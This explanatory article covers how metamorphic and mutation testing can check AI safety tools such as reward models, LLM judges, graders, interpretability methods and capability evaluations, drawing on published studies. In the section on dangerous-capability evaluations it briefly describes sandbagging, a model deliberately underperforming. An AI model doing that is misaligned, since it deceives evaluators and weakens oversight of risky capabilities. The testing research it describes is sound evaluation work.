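# Metamorphic and mutation testing of AI safety tools

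## Checking a program when nobody knows the right answer

Software engineers developed mutation testing in the 1970s and metamorphic testing in the late 1990s, both for conventional code. A metamorphic test runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as a correct program's would be. A mutation test plants a known fault in a program and checks whether the program's existing tests detect it. AI safety researchers face a similar difficulty in checking their safety tools, which they use to understand, score or evaluate AI models, because there is no answer key for most of what these tools report.

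### The oracle problem

Every software test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right or wrong. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle can be a pocket calculator. The oracle problem is the lack of a practical or reliable oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Testers use substitutes instead. One is a second, independently written version of the program. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because both contain the same mistake. The last resort is usually a person who judges each output, which is slow and not always accurate.

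Language models make the problem worse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that several summaries or answers may be equally acceptable, that the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs, and that developers often state the requirement only as a broad aim such as "helpful" or "harmless". Nobody can turn such an aim into an exact expected output. A tool that inspects or scores a language model has to handle all these difficulties, and its own output is often just as hard to check.

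Two kinds of safety tool come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. An attribution method scores how much each part of the input, such as a word or pixel, contributed to one prediction. Nobody has an independent record of the true explanation to check those scores against. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output) as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each item matches a recognisable concept, but they have no list of the concepts the model uses.

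Other tools attach a score or a label to what a model produces. A reward model is trained to score responses, usually on people's choices between pairs of responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or classify another model's output, for instance as a refusal or as dangerous advice. In both cases the true value of a response is unknown, and careful human raters may disagree about it. A grader decides whether an attempt at an evaluation task succeeded. It may be a judge or ordinary code, such as a script that runs a submitted program against a set of tests. Although many tasks have definite solutions, graders can still be hard to check because models submit solutions that the grader's developer never foresaw.

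A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a skilled cyberattack. A genuine success shows that the model can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The evaluators may also have done too little elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance. They cannot compare their result with the true limit of the model's ability, because that limit is what they are trying to find.

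### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, began with tests that a program had already passed, which testers normally set aside. They assumed that the program still contained an error, and used each passed test and its output to build new tests aimed at that error.

One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that the route exists, but confirming that no shorter one exists is impractical in a large network. However, if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. And if the route passes through *v*, the shortest distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the total. In a small network, a faulty version returned a plausible route of length 34. Swapping the endpoints exposed the error, and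 so did splitting the route at an intermediate point.

The method can help even when an oracle is available. Another of their programs solves systems of linear equations, and a tester can check its answer by substituting it back into the equations. A faulty version solved a system of three equations correctly and so passed that check. When Chen and colleagues reordered the equations, which cannot change the solution, the faulty version reported that no solution existed.

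The general definition, in the form that Zheng and colleagues give it, is short. Let *f* : *X* → *Y* be the function that the program should compute. A metamorphic relation is a property of *f* that involves *n* ≥ 2 inputs and their outputs:

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), where *R* ⊂ *X*ⁿ × *Y*ⁿ.

The first *k* inputs, with 1 ≤ *k* < *n*, are the source cases. The remaining inputs are the follow-up cases, which the tester constructs by changing the source cases as the relation describes. The tester may also use the source outputs. In the network example, the tester has to see the first route before splitting it.

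The sine function gives a worked example. For every *x*, sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.234 can still test a program that computes it, in four steps:

1. Generate a source case, here *x*₁ = 1.234.
2. Transform it into a follow-up case, *x*₂ = π − 1.234 ≈ 1.9076.
3. Run the program on both.
4. Check that the two outputs are equal, apart from rounding error.

Suppose the programmer approximated sine with *x* − *x*³/6, the first two terms of its infinite series. The program returns 0.9208 for the source case and 0.7507 for the follow-up case. A correct program could not return both, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer.

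Passing a metamorphic test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness but not a sufficient one, and wrong programs can satisfy it. For example, a program might return 4*x*(π − *x*)/π², a parabola that roughly follows the sine curve between 0 and π. It gives 0.9540 for both 1.234 and π − 1.234, so it satisfies sin(π − *x*) = sin *x* exactly, but the true value is 0.9438. A second relation, sin(−*x*) = −sin *x*, catches this program, which returns −2.1883 for −1.234 where the relation requires −0.9540. Even if the tester adds a third relation, sin² *x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1, a program with a sign error that returns −sin *x* satisfies all three, and every nonzero value it returns is wrong. Checking one known value, sin(π/2) = 1, would reveal the error. Metamorphic tests therefore belong alongside whatever direct checks the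 tester can make, and Chen and colleagues proposed them as a supplement to other ways of selecting tests.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A valid metamorphic relation, used as an oracle, is complete but in general unsound. An invalid relation is not even complete, so a correct program can violate it and cause a false alarm.

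A relation can be looser than an equation, and it need not involve numbers. Barr and colleagues describe tests of web search engines which check that a search for pages matching either of two queries returns at least as many pages as a search for one of them alone. The tester does not need to know how many pages the web contains. Testing safety tools often requires looser relations like this, such as "the score should not rise" or "the label should stay the same".

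### Mutation testing

Metamorphic testing examines a program, while mutation testing examines the program's tests. Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in a student paper in 1971, and the best-known early account is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The standard vocabulary appears in Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*. A mutation operator is a rule for making small changes to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or". Each application of the rule produces a mutant, a copy of the program with one known fault in it. The tester first confirms that the original program passes the tests, then runs the same tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result differs from the original's. A mutant that no test kills survives. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every possible input,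 so that no test could ever kill them. These are equivalent mutants, and the mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants that are not equivalent.

Suppose a filter lets a message through if its risk score is less than 50 and blocks it otherwise. PIT, a mutation testing tool for Java, has an operator that replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to". Applying it to this filter changes the result only for messages that score exactly 50, which the filter now lets through.

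| Risk score in the test | Original (score < 50) | Mutant (score ≤ 50) | Does the test kill the mutant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | allow | allow | No |
| 90 | block | block | No |
| 50 | block | allow | Yes |

Testing the filter only at 10 and 90 would run every line but give no evidence about the boundary. Those two tests do kill a cruder mutant that replaces "less than" with "greater than", so their mutation score over the two mutants is 1/2. Adding the test at 50 raises the score to 1.

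Offutt's *A Practical System for Mutation Testing* sets three conditions for a test to kill a mutant. The test must reach the changed statement, the change must put the program into a wrong internal state, and that state must affect the output. The tests at 10 and 90 meet the first condition but not the second, because the comparison gives the same result in the mutant and the original.

Equivalent mutants are harder to deal with. Offutt uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, *I* and *J*. It sets the result to *I*, then changes it to *J* if *J* is less than *I*. One mutant compares *J* with the current result instead of with *I*. The result equals *I* at that point, so the mutant behaves the same as the original and no test can kill it. The boundary operator also produces an equivalent mutant here, although it produced a real fault in the filter. With "less than or equal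 to", the function behaves differently only when *I* and *J* are equal, and then it returns the same number either way. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, and people often have to sort out the survivors by hand. Even this three-line function has 44 mutants under the operators that Offutt used.

### Why small faults might be enough

Mutants contain small, artificial faults. Whether a test suite that detects these faults would also detect real ones depends on two assumptions, which Jia and Harman trace to 1978 work by DeMillo and colleagues. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are correct or need only a few small changes to be correct. The coupling effect is that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect most of the complex ones.

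Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out the argument in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let *f* be the function that a program *P* should compute, and let Φ be the set of programs close to *P*. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, if *P* does not compute *f*, some program *Q* in Φ does. Suppose that *P* gives the right outputs on all the test data, and that every program in Φ that behaves differently from *P* gives a different output on at least one test input. If *P* were wrong, *Q* would behave differently from *P*, so their outputs would have to differ on some test input. But *Q* computes *f*, so it gives the right outputs on all the test data, as *P* does. This is a contradiction, so *P* must be correct.

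Φ is normally far too large to check in full. The coupling effect lets the tester use only a small subset of it, the mutants with a single change. Budd and colleagues proved that this shortcut works for decision tables, a restricted class of programs in which each rule matches a pattern of yes-or-no conditions to a set of actions. The proof requires that no two rules prescribe the same actions. When they dropped that requirement, they found two tables that gave the same results on a set of inputs that killed all the mutants of one table, but different results on another input.

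For ordinary software, the evidence favours the coupling effect. Jia and Harman describe an experiment on small programs in which tests written to kill the mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three. That experiment used only artificial faults, but *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) cites several extensive studies in which a test suite's ability to detect mutants correlated with its ability to detect real bugs. The same paper calls the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis inconclusive. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) doubt that either assumption carries over easily to neural networks, which are produced by an automated training procedure rather than written line by line by a programmer.

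### The part that the safety tool plays

Panichella and Liem also complain that researchers who apply mutation testing to machine learning often don't make clear what they are mutating and what they are assessing. In ordinary software, the tester mutates the program to assess the tests. Some mutation operators for machine learning put wrong labels on training data. Panichella and Liem regard training data as tests that the model must learn to pass, so in their view these operators change the tests rather than the program.

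The same confusion can arise with safety tools, because a tool can have either role. It is the program under test in a metamorphic test, but in a mutation test it takes the place of the test suite, and the tester mutates whatever the tool inspects.

| | Metamorphic test | Mutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the safety tool | Program under test | Test suite |
| What the tester changes | The tool's input, in a way that has a predictable effect on a correct tool's output | The model, response or solution that the tool inspects, by planting a known fault |
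| What the tester compares | The tool's outputs on the source and follow-up cases | The tool's outputs on the original and the mutant |
| Sign of a defect in the tool | A violated relation | A surviving mutant |
| Innocent explanation to rule out | The relation or the changed input was invalid | The mutant is equivalent to the original |
| Defects that a clean result can miss | Wrong outputs that happen to satisfy the relation | Blindness to faults unlike the planted ones |

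To test an attribution method, a sparse autoencoder or a capability evaluation, a tester mutates a model. To test a reward model or a judge, the tester mutates a response, and to test a grader, a solution to the task. For example, a tester might insert a factual error into a good answer and check whether the reward model lowers its score. If the score falls by more than chance would explain, the reward model has killed the mutant.

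Testing an oracle this way has a precedent in ordinary software. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, describes a tool that helps Java programmers improve their oracles. The tool generates new test cases to find correct behaviour that the oracle rejects, and uses mutation testing to find faulty behaviour that the oracle accepts.

The two methods overlap. The factual-error test is also a metamorphic test, with the good answer as the source case, the spoiled answer as the follow-up case, and "the second score must be lower" as the relation. The mutation terms are still worth keeping for such tests, because mutation testing requires the tester to count survivors, check whether each was really faulty, and ask whether the planted faults resemble real ones.

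Both methods get around the oracle problem by replacing an absolute judgement with a comparison. A tester who doesn't know what score an answer deserves may still be confident that it deserves a lower one after someone reverses its conclusion.

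## Writing relations that a correct tool must satisfy

A tester derives metamorphic relations from what the tool should measure. Take a judge whose developer says it rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Correcting the spelling of a street name leaves the toxicity unchanged, so the score should stay the same. Adding an insult to a polite paragraph increases the toxicity, so the score should not fall. Each pairing of an edit with a prediction about the outputs is a candidate relation. The tester then looks for cases in which even a perfect judge would violate the relation. For example, a relation that requires the score to rise cannot hold for a text that already scores 1.

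*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues) presents Nomos, a language for writing relations together with their conditions. A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, some code that runs the model, and a postcondition on the outputs. One example tests a model that rates a criminal's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. The specification adds between one and ten felonies to a person's record and checks that the predicted risk has not gone down. If the new total exceeds 20 felonies, the test program discards the case and tries another, so unrealistic records cannot cause false alarms.

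### Necessary and merely expected relations

A correct program can violate a relation that looks reasonable. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) shows this for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. One classifier, *k*-nearest neighbours, gives a new item the most common label among the *k* training examples most similar to it. Swapping two columns of the data, such as height and weight, cannot change which examples are most similar, so if the label changes, the program has a defect.

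Their list also includes a relation that a correct program can violate. If the program labels an item A, deleting all the examples of another class should not change that label. Suppose that *k* is 7 and the nearest neighbours are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so the program correctly answers A. If the tester deletes every B, the next two nearest examples take their places. If both are Cs, C wins by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues use relations that are not strictly necessary for correctness in what they call validation. A violation then shows that the program departs from what its users expect, which may or may not be because of a defect.

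Mathematics can sometimes show whether a relation is necessary. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation as a rare field with an endless supply of provably valid relations. For example, adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable result. In most other fields, according to the paper, people guess relations, mine them from existing material or crowd-source them, and cannot be sure that they are valid. Relations for safety tools can almost never be proved valid, because no theorem covers what counts as "toxic" or "helpful".

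### Five kinds of relation

In the table below, *s*(*x*) is the score that a tool gives to a text *x*, and *x*′ is the text after an edit.

| Kind | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | *s*(*x*′) = *s*(*x*) | Changing the city named in a message to an airline does not change its sentiment score. |
| Expected direction | *s*(*x*′) ≤ *s*(*x*), or the reverse | Adding "You are lame." to the message does not make its score more positive. |
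| Monotonicity | *s*(*x*₁) ≤ *s*(*x*₂) ≤ *s*(*x*₃) and so on, where each text has more of the measured property than the last | Toxicity scores never fall as a tester adds one insult after another. |
| Subadditivity | *s*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *s*(*x*) + *s*(*y*), where *x* + *y* is the two texts joined together | A privacy filter counts no more people in two joined passages than in the two passages separately. |
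| Repeatability | Two runs on the same *x* give the same score | A judge gives the same essay the same mark twice. |

With a noisy tool, each of these needs a tolerance for small differences.

Whether a tool should satisfy subadditivity depends on what it measures. The privacy filter should satisfy it, because a person who appears in both passages counts only once in the joined text. A judge of dangerous content should sometimes violate it, because two fragments of a recipe for a poison may be harmless separately but dangerous together. The joined text should then score higher than the sum of the fragments' scores.

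A useless tool can satisfy all five relations. If a judge gives every text a score of 0.5, its scores never change under an irrelevant edit, never move in the wrong direction and never vary between runs. The joined text in the subadditivity test also scores 0.5, which is less than 0.5 + 0.5. The tester therefore also needs relations that require the output to change. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs two edits for this reason. One adds a redundant clause to a problem, stating that all the quantities are exactly as given, and the answer must stay the same. The other changes something the answer depends on, such as the direction of a comparison, and the answer must normally change. A model that has memorised the original answer and repeats it despite the new condition passes the first test but fails the second.

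### Why one edit needs several relations

The right relation for an edit depends on the tool. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives the example of adding relevant detail to a summary. A judge of concision should lower its score. A judge of coverage, which checks whether the summary includes the important points, should raise its score if the detail supplies a missing point. A general-purpose test that assumes length doesn't affect scores would be wrong for both judges. Changing the layout should not affect the score from a judge of faithfulness, which checks whether a summary agrees with its source, but it may reasonably affect the score from a judge of professionalism.

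The right relation also depends on the form of the tool's output. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should leave the label "positive" unchanged. If the tool returns a number, the same kind of edit may change the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) points out that replacing "great" with "superb" may raise a sentiment score. A tester could keep the edit and weaken the relation to "the score should not fall". This avoids a false alarm when the score correctly rises, but the test can no longer detect a score that rises far too much. Zheng and colleagues regard this trade-off between missed failures and false alarms as a central problem in testing language models.

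### From classifiers to language models

Xie and colleagues wrote their relations for two simple classifiers and used them to find defects in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. They also planted faults in the code and found that the relations were very effective at detecting them. They warned that a program could be faulty even if it achieved the expected accuracy on held-out data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to language software with a method called CheckList. The user lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three types of test for each. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers. Invariance tests and directional expectation tests, which Ribeiro and colleagues based on metamorphic testing, do not need known answers. The airline examples in the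 table above are theirs.

The CheckList paper applied these tests to commercial sentiment tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Adding a clearly negative phrase made Google's score more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 0.8% for Microsoft's and 5.0% for Amazon's. Switching place names changed the three tools' predictions in 7% to 21% of cases. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

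Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind on language models. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks, including ten for detecting toxicity and eleven for content moderation. They implemented 36 of these in a tool called LLMORPH and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one statement follows from another, rate sentiment, and name the relationship between two people or things. On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, with rates for single relations ranging from almost zero to 80%.

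*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o. According to the passage, the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question was what features glaciers form. The model correctly replied "unknown", since the answer was not in the passage. After LLMORPH added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

Cho and colleagues chose test data with correct answers so that they could compare the relations with conventional testing. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the source case was wrong but the relation still held, probably because the model often made a similar mistake on the follow-up case. In only about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation was violated, so the relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. However, in a further 11% of tests, the relation was violated although the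 source answer was right, and some of these violations came from errors on the follow-up case that the existing labels could not have revealed.

### False alarms, and violations without an obvious fix

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the reported violations by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine errors by the model. They took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so this figure is an average across combinations, not the share of all reported violations that were genuine. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

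The most common cause was a bad edit. Under one relation, a misspelling should not change the answer, but the tool turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which made the question hard to understand. Other edits changed too little when the relation required a different answer. Cho and colleagues consider such errors inherent in testing language. A program can negate a number exactly, but an instruction like "replace keywords with unrelated terms" leaves room for interpretation.

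Comparing outputs also caused false alarms. For free-text answers, LLMORPH used a small language model to measure the similarity of two answers, and treated a score above 0.8 as agreement. It sometimes found no agreement between "unknown" and a longer reply that meant the same thing. It also reported a violation when a model described the relationship between Charles I and Charles II as "son" in one answer and "successor" in the other, although both are acceptable.

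Repeating a test does not remove the false alarms that come from bad edits. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violated tests until each had run ten times. Among those they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms from bad edits recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the genuine errors. Each run used the same faulty follow-up case, so a violation could recur because of a mistake in the test.

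Even a genuine violation may not show a developer what to repair. In ordinary software, a failed test can usually be traced to a particular piece of code. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data that the tester has never seen. A developer can change the prompt, filter the outputs or train the model further, but the violation does not show which of these will work. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system, and checking whether the failure rate changes whenever the model or prompt does. If the rate of false alarms is fairly steady, they distort that comparison less than they distort a count of faults.

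### A fixed library of tests for judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND that applies a fixed set of tests to any judge. The tool uses a language model to edit the responses that the judge will score. Some edits reverse the correct verdict, so the judge's verdict should reverse too. Others paraphrase the response or change its layout or length while keeping its content, so the score should stay the same. The tool also submits identical responses repeatedly, and generates new responses that should earn each mark on a scale. People can optionally review the edited responses before the judge scores them.

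Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all of them. The judges did worst on student essays, which they had to mark from 1 to 6. On average they gave the expected mark 60% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 35% to 53% of the time after the three kinds of layout change. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs judges more than wording does. The evidence for this is weak, because the judges gave the expected mark only 37.5% of the time on essays repeated unchanged. Much of the apparent sensitivity to layout could therefore be ordinary inconsistency. Each test also used only ten essays.

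Human review mattered most for records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. An editing model was asked to insert violations of the scoring rules into 16 of these records, and reviewers had to correct 14 of the results. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the editing model's safety training, which limited its ability to write harmful content. When the model was asked to make records comply with the rules, reviewers corrected only 2 of 16. Without review, many of the supposed violations might not have been violations, and a judge that correctly passed them would have appeared to fail.

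### Generating relations automatically

A fixed library cannot cover every criterion, and writing new relations by hand takes time and expertise, but language models can propose them. In an early experiment that Zheng and colleagues describe, ChatGPT suggested correct relations for nine systems, but many of its other suggestions were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. A more structured method, in which the model checked its own proposals and experts gave feedback, did better on a program used in the safety design of thermal-hydraulic systems, finding all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. Zheng and colleagues warn that automation may replace the shortage of relations with a "validity bottleneck", because someone still has to check which proposals are sound.

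SANE, the system by Ludwick and Hsiao, automates both the proposals and the checks. It starts from six general requirements for a judge. Three of them are monotonicity, subadditivity and repeatability. The others are, in their usual senses, robustness to irrelevant changes, dynamic range (using the whole scale and not just a narrow part of it) and calibration (giving scores that mean what they should mean). These six stay the same for every judge. An AI agent then works out what they imply for a particular one:

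1. It reads the judge's specification, its implementation and some typical inputs.
2. It identifies the capabilities that the judge needs.
3. For each capability it writes recipes, each consisting of an edit and the relation that should hold afterwards.
4. It carries out each recipe on real texts to produce test cases.

For a toxicity judge, the agent identified the ability to recognise toxicity without swear words. It took a neutral paragraph about a neighbourhood sustainability programme and added a politely worded sentence comparing a local residents' group to a daycare room and recommending large print and pictures. The relation is *s*(edited) ≥ *s*(original) − *ε*, where *s* is the judge's toxicity score and *ε* is an allowance for noise. A judge that only looked for offensive words could still satisfy this relation by giving both texts the same low score, because the relation does not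 require the score to rise.

### Counting valid cases

Ludwick and Hsiao separate three ways in which a generated test can go wrong. Let *A* mean that the recipe fits the judge's purpose, *Z* that the edited text really carries out the recipe, and *I* that the expected relation applies to this particular pair of texts. A case is valid, written *J*, only if all three are true. By the chain rule of probability,

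Pr(*J*) = Pr(*A*) × Pr(*Z* | *A*) × Pr(*I* | *A*, *Z*).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second factor is the proportion of cases that carry out the edit among those whose recipe fits the judge.

Ludwick and Hsiao used SANE to test judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the recipes and cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then answered each validity question three times, and Ludwick and Hsiao used the majority answer. For comparison, they ran the Judge Reliability Harness on the same source texts, using Claude Opus 5 as its generator and no human review.

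| Validity question | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recipe fit the judge? | 0.812 | 0.714 |
| If so, does the text carry out the edit? | 0.708 | 0.860 |
| If so, does the relation apply to this case? | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.606 |

For SANE, 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57. The largest loss came from texts that did not make the edit. Bad edits were also the most common cause of LLMORPH's false alarms.

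SANE proposed 133 recipes. At ten cases each, they would produce 1,330 cases, about 575 of them invalid. If a tester ran all the cases without validation and counted 400 violations, anywhere from none to all of them could be real faults, because a violation on an invalid case is not evidence against the judge. A perfect judge that violated the stated relation on every invalid case would have a failure rate of 43%. Discarding the unsuitable recipes would help, but three in ten of the remaining cases would still be invalid.

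Invalid cases can hide faults too. If the editing model was supposed to add an insult but left the text unchanged, the relation "the score should not fall" holds automatically. The tester then records a pass, even though the judge was not tested on an insult. An unfiltered pass rate is therefore as hard to interpret as an unfiltered count of violations.

### How much the tailored tests added

Across the five judges, SANE produced 108 distinct recipes that suited their judge, while the Judge Reliability Harness had seven. But the harness can reuse a recipe for several judges, and its seven recipes gave 25 suitable recipe-judge pairs. Comparing 108 with 25 is fairer for counting how many different tests the judges faced.

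Ludwick and Hsiao counted a recipe as usable if at least six of its ten cases were valid. By this rule, SANE had 77 usable recipes, 31 of which exposed at least one violation, and the harness had 21, of which 10 did. SANE found violations in all five judges, whereas the harness found none in the judges of professionalism and toxicity. SANE's advantage shrank when all ten cases had to be valid. It then had 22 usable recipes, 8 of which exposed a violation, and the harness had 14, of which 7 did.

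A test that finds more violations is not necessarily better, so Ludwick and Hsiao also checked whether the results agreed with human judgement. They used each of 11 language models as the faithfulness judge and ranked the models by how well their scores separated summaries that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. They then ranked the same models by the proportion of valid metamorphic tests each passed. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. The harness gave similarly high pass rates to models of very different quality.

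This is good evidence that tailored relations can measure something people care about, but it covers only one criterion. The harness's ranking was based on 55 valid cases and SANE's on 165, so part of the difference may come from the harness's smaller sample. For the other four criteria, nobody has shown that judges that pass more of SANE's tests agree better with people. All the source texts, including those for the toxicity judge, came from a summarisation dataset.

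The validity figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgments. If it approved unsuitable cases, some of the violations Ludwick and Hsiao count as faults are false alarms, and if it rejected suitable ones, the true yield is higher than 0.57. They acknowledge that human annotators would independently estimate the model's error rate. A tester who adopts this method could have people answer the same three questions for a random sample of cases, including some the model rejected.

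## Making faulty versions that resemble real faults

The value of a mutation test depends on the faults the tester plants. If an auditing tool flags every model with randomly scrambled internals, that gives little reason to expect it to flag a model that learned something harmful from bad data. Researchers have therefore tried to make mutants that behave like real faults, and to measure how closely they do.

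### What a tester can change

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and the connections between them have weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A tester can plant a fault before training, by altering the data or the training code and then retraining the model, or after training, by editing the trained model. Researchers call these pre-training and post-training mutation, but developers of language models use the same words for two stages of ordinary training, so "before training" and "after training" are clearer.

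AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software, can fail in additional places. A tester can change an agent's instructions, the tools it may call, the underlying model, or the context, which is the material the model receives as input.

| What the tester changes | Examples of operators | Main cost of each mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Give some examples the wrong label; delete some examples | A new training run, usually repeated several times |
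| Training code and settings | Lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights); replace the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) | A new training run, usually repeated several times |
| Trained network | Add random noise to some weights; block a neuron's output; swap two neurons | Running the tests on the edited network |
| Agent's prompt | Delete an instruction; insert distracting text | Repeated runs of the agent |
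| Agent's tools | Remove a tool; make a tool return errors; permit a forbidden tool | Repeated runs of the agent |
| Agent's model | Substitute a different model or an older version | Repeated runs of the agent |
| Agent's context | Cut the material short; add irrelevant documents | Repeated runs of the agent |

The first operators designed for neural networks date from 2018. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defined eight for use before training and eight for use afterwards. It gave everyday reasons for many of the first group, such as people mislabelling data, bad weather adding noise to photographs, and programmers forgetting lines of code. However, it stated that the operators were meant only to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human faults directly. MuNN (Shen, Wan and Chen, 2018) has five operators that delete or replace neurons, weights and other parts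 of a trained network.

Ma and colleagues tried their operators on networks that classify small images, comparing test sets drawn evenly from all ten classes with test sets drawn mostly from one. The even sets caused more errors on the mutants in every comparison, as better tests should. This shows that testers can use mutants to tell a good test set from an obviously poor one, but it doesn't show whether the mutants resemble real faults.

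DeepCrime, which Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella published in 2021, is based on real faults. Its developers studied questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, bug reports on GitHub and interviews with experts. They proposed 35 mutation operators and implemented 24, all of which act before training. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that these 24 operators are based on 793 real faults. One operator copies examples of the most common class and gives the copies another class's label. Others shorten training or remove the validation data, which developers use to check progress during training.

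Many of these operators also need a setting, such as the percentage of labels to change. DeepCrime searches for settings at which the tests can kill the mutant, but not too easily. It uses binary search for percentages and other ranges, repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and tries every entry in lists such as the available loss functions.

The operators for agents are more recent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines twelve, covering the prompt, tools, model and context. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) defines fourteen for systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Its example is an airline's customer-service system with one agent that directs requests, one that answers common questions and one that changes seat bookings. One mutant removes the link to the question-answering agent. Another lets that agent change seat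 bookings, which the original system forbids.

Some of these edits are not faults. One of Bhardwaj's prompt operators replaces a word with a synonym, such as "summarize" with "condense", and a well-designed agent should behave the same afterwards. A test suite that reports no difference may therefore be working correctly. It makes more sense to use that edit in a metamorphic test of the agent, with "the behaviour should not change" as the relation, and to calculate the mutation score only from edits that make the agent worse.

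### Mutants and real bugs in ordinary software

For conventional programs, there is good evidence that tests which detect mutants also detect real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites three supporting studies. Among them, Just and colleagues (2014) studied several Java projects and found a significant correlation between a test suite's mutation score and its ability to detect real faults. Laurent and colleagues (2022) again found high coupling between mutants and real faults on a broader set of projects.

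*The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) adopts Just and colleagues' definition of coupling for a single mutant. A mutant is coupled to a real fault if every test that kills it also reveals the fault. Suppose a bug makes tests 3 and 7 fail in a suite of ten. A mutant that only test 3 kills is coupled to the bug, because anyone who writes a test to kill the mutant is likely to catch the bug too. If test 5 also killed the mutant, the two would not be coupled, because a tester could kill the mutant with test 5 and still miss the bug.

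The largest of the three studies comes from Google, where developers see surviving mutants while colleagues review their code. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed 14.7 million mutants from about 663,000 code changes. They also examined changes that had introduced high-priority bugs. Mutation testing would have reported a surviving mutant in the faulty change, and the tests developers later added with the fix killed it. The mutant could have prompted someone to write the missing test before the bug caused harm, but the study cannot show that anyone would have.

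### How closely planted faults match real ones in neural networks

Training a neural network involves chance, which complicates the definition of coupling. Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models that make different mistakes, so a test input may kill a mutant in one run and not in another. Ahmed and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with probabilities. They started with 221 faults in four public datasets and kept the 86 that they could reproduce and measure. Each fault came with a repaired version, or they could construct one. They mutated the repaired version with DeepCrime before training and with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, after training.

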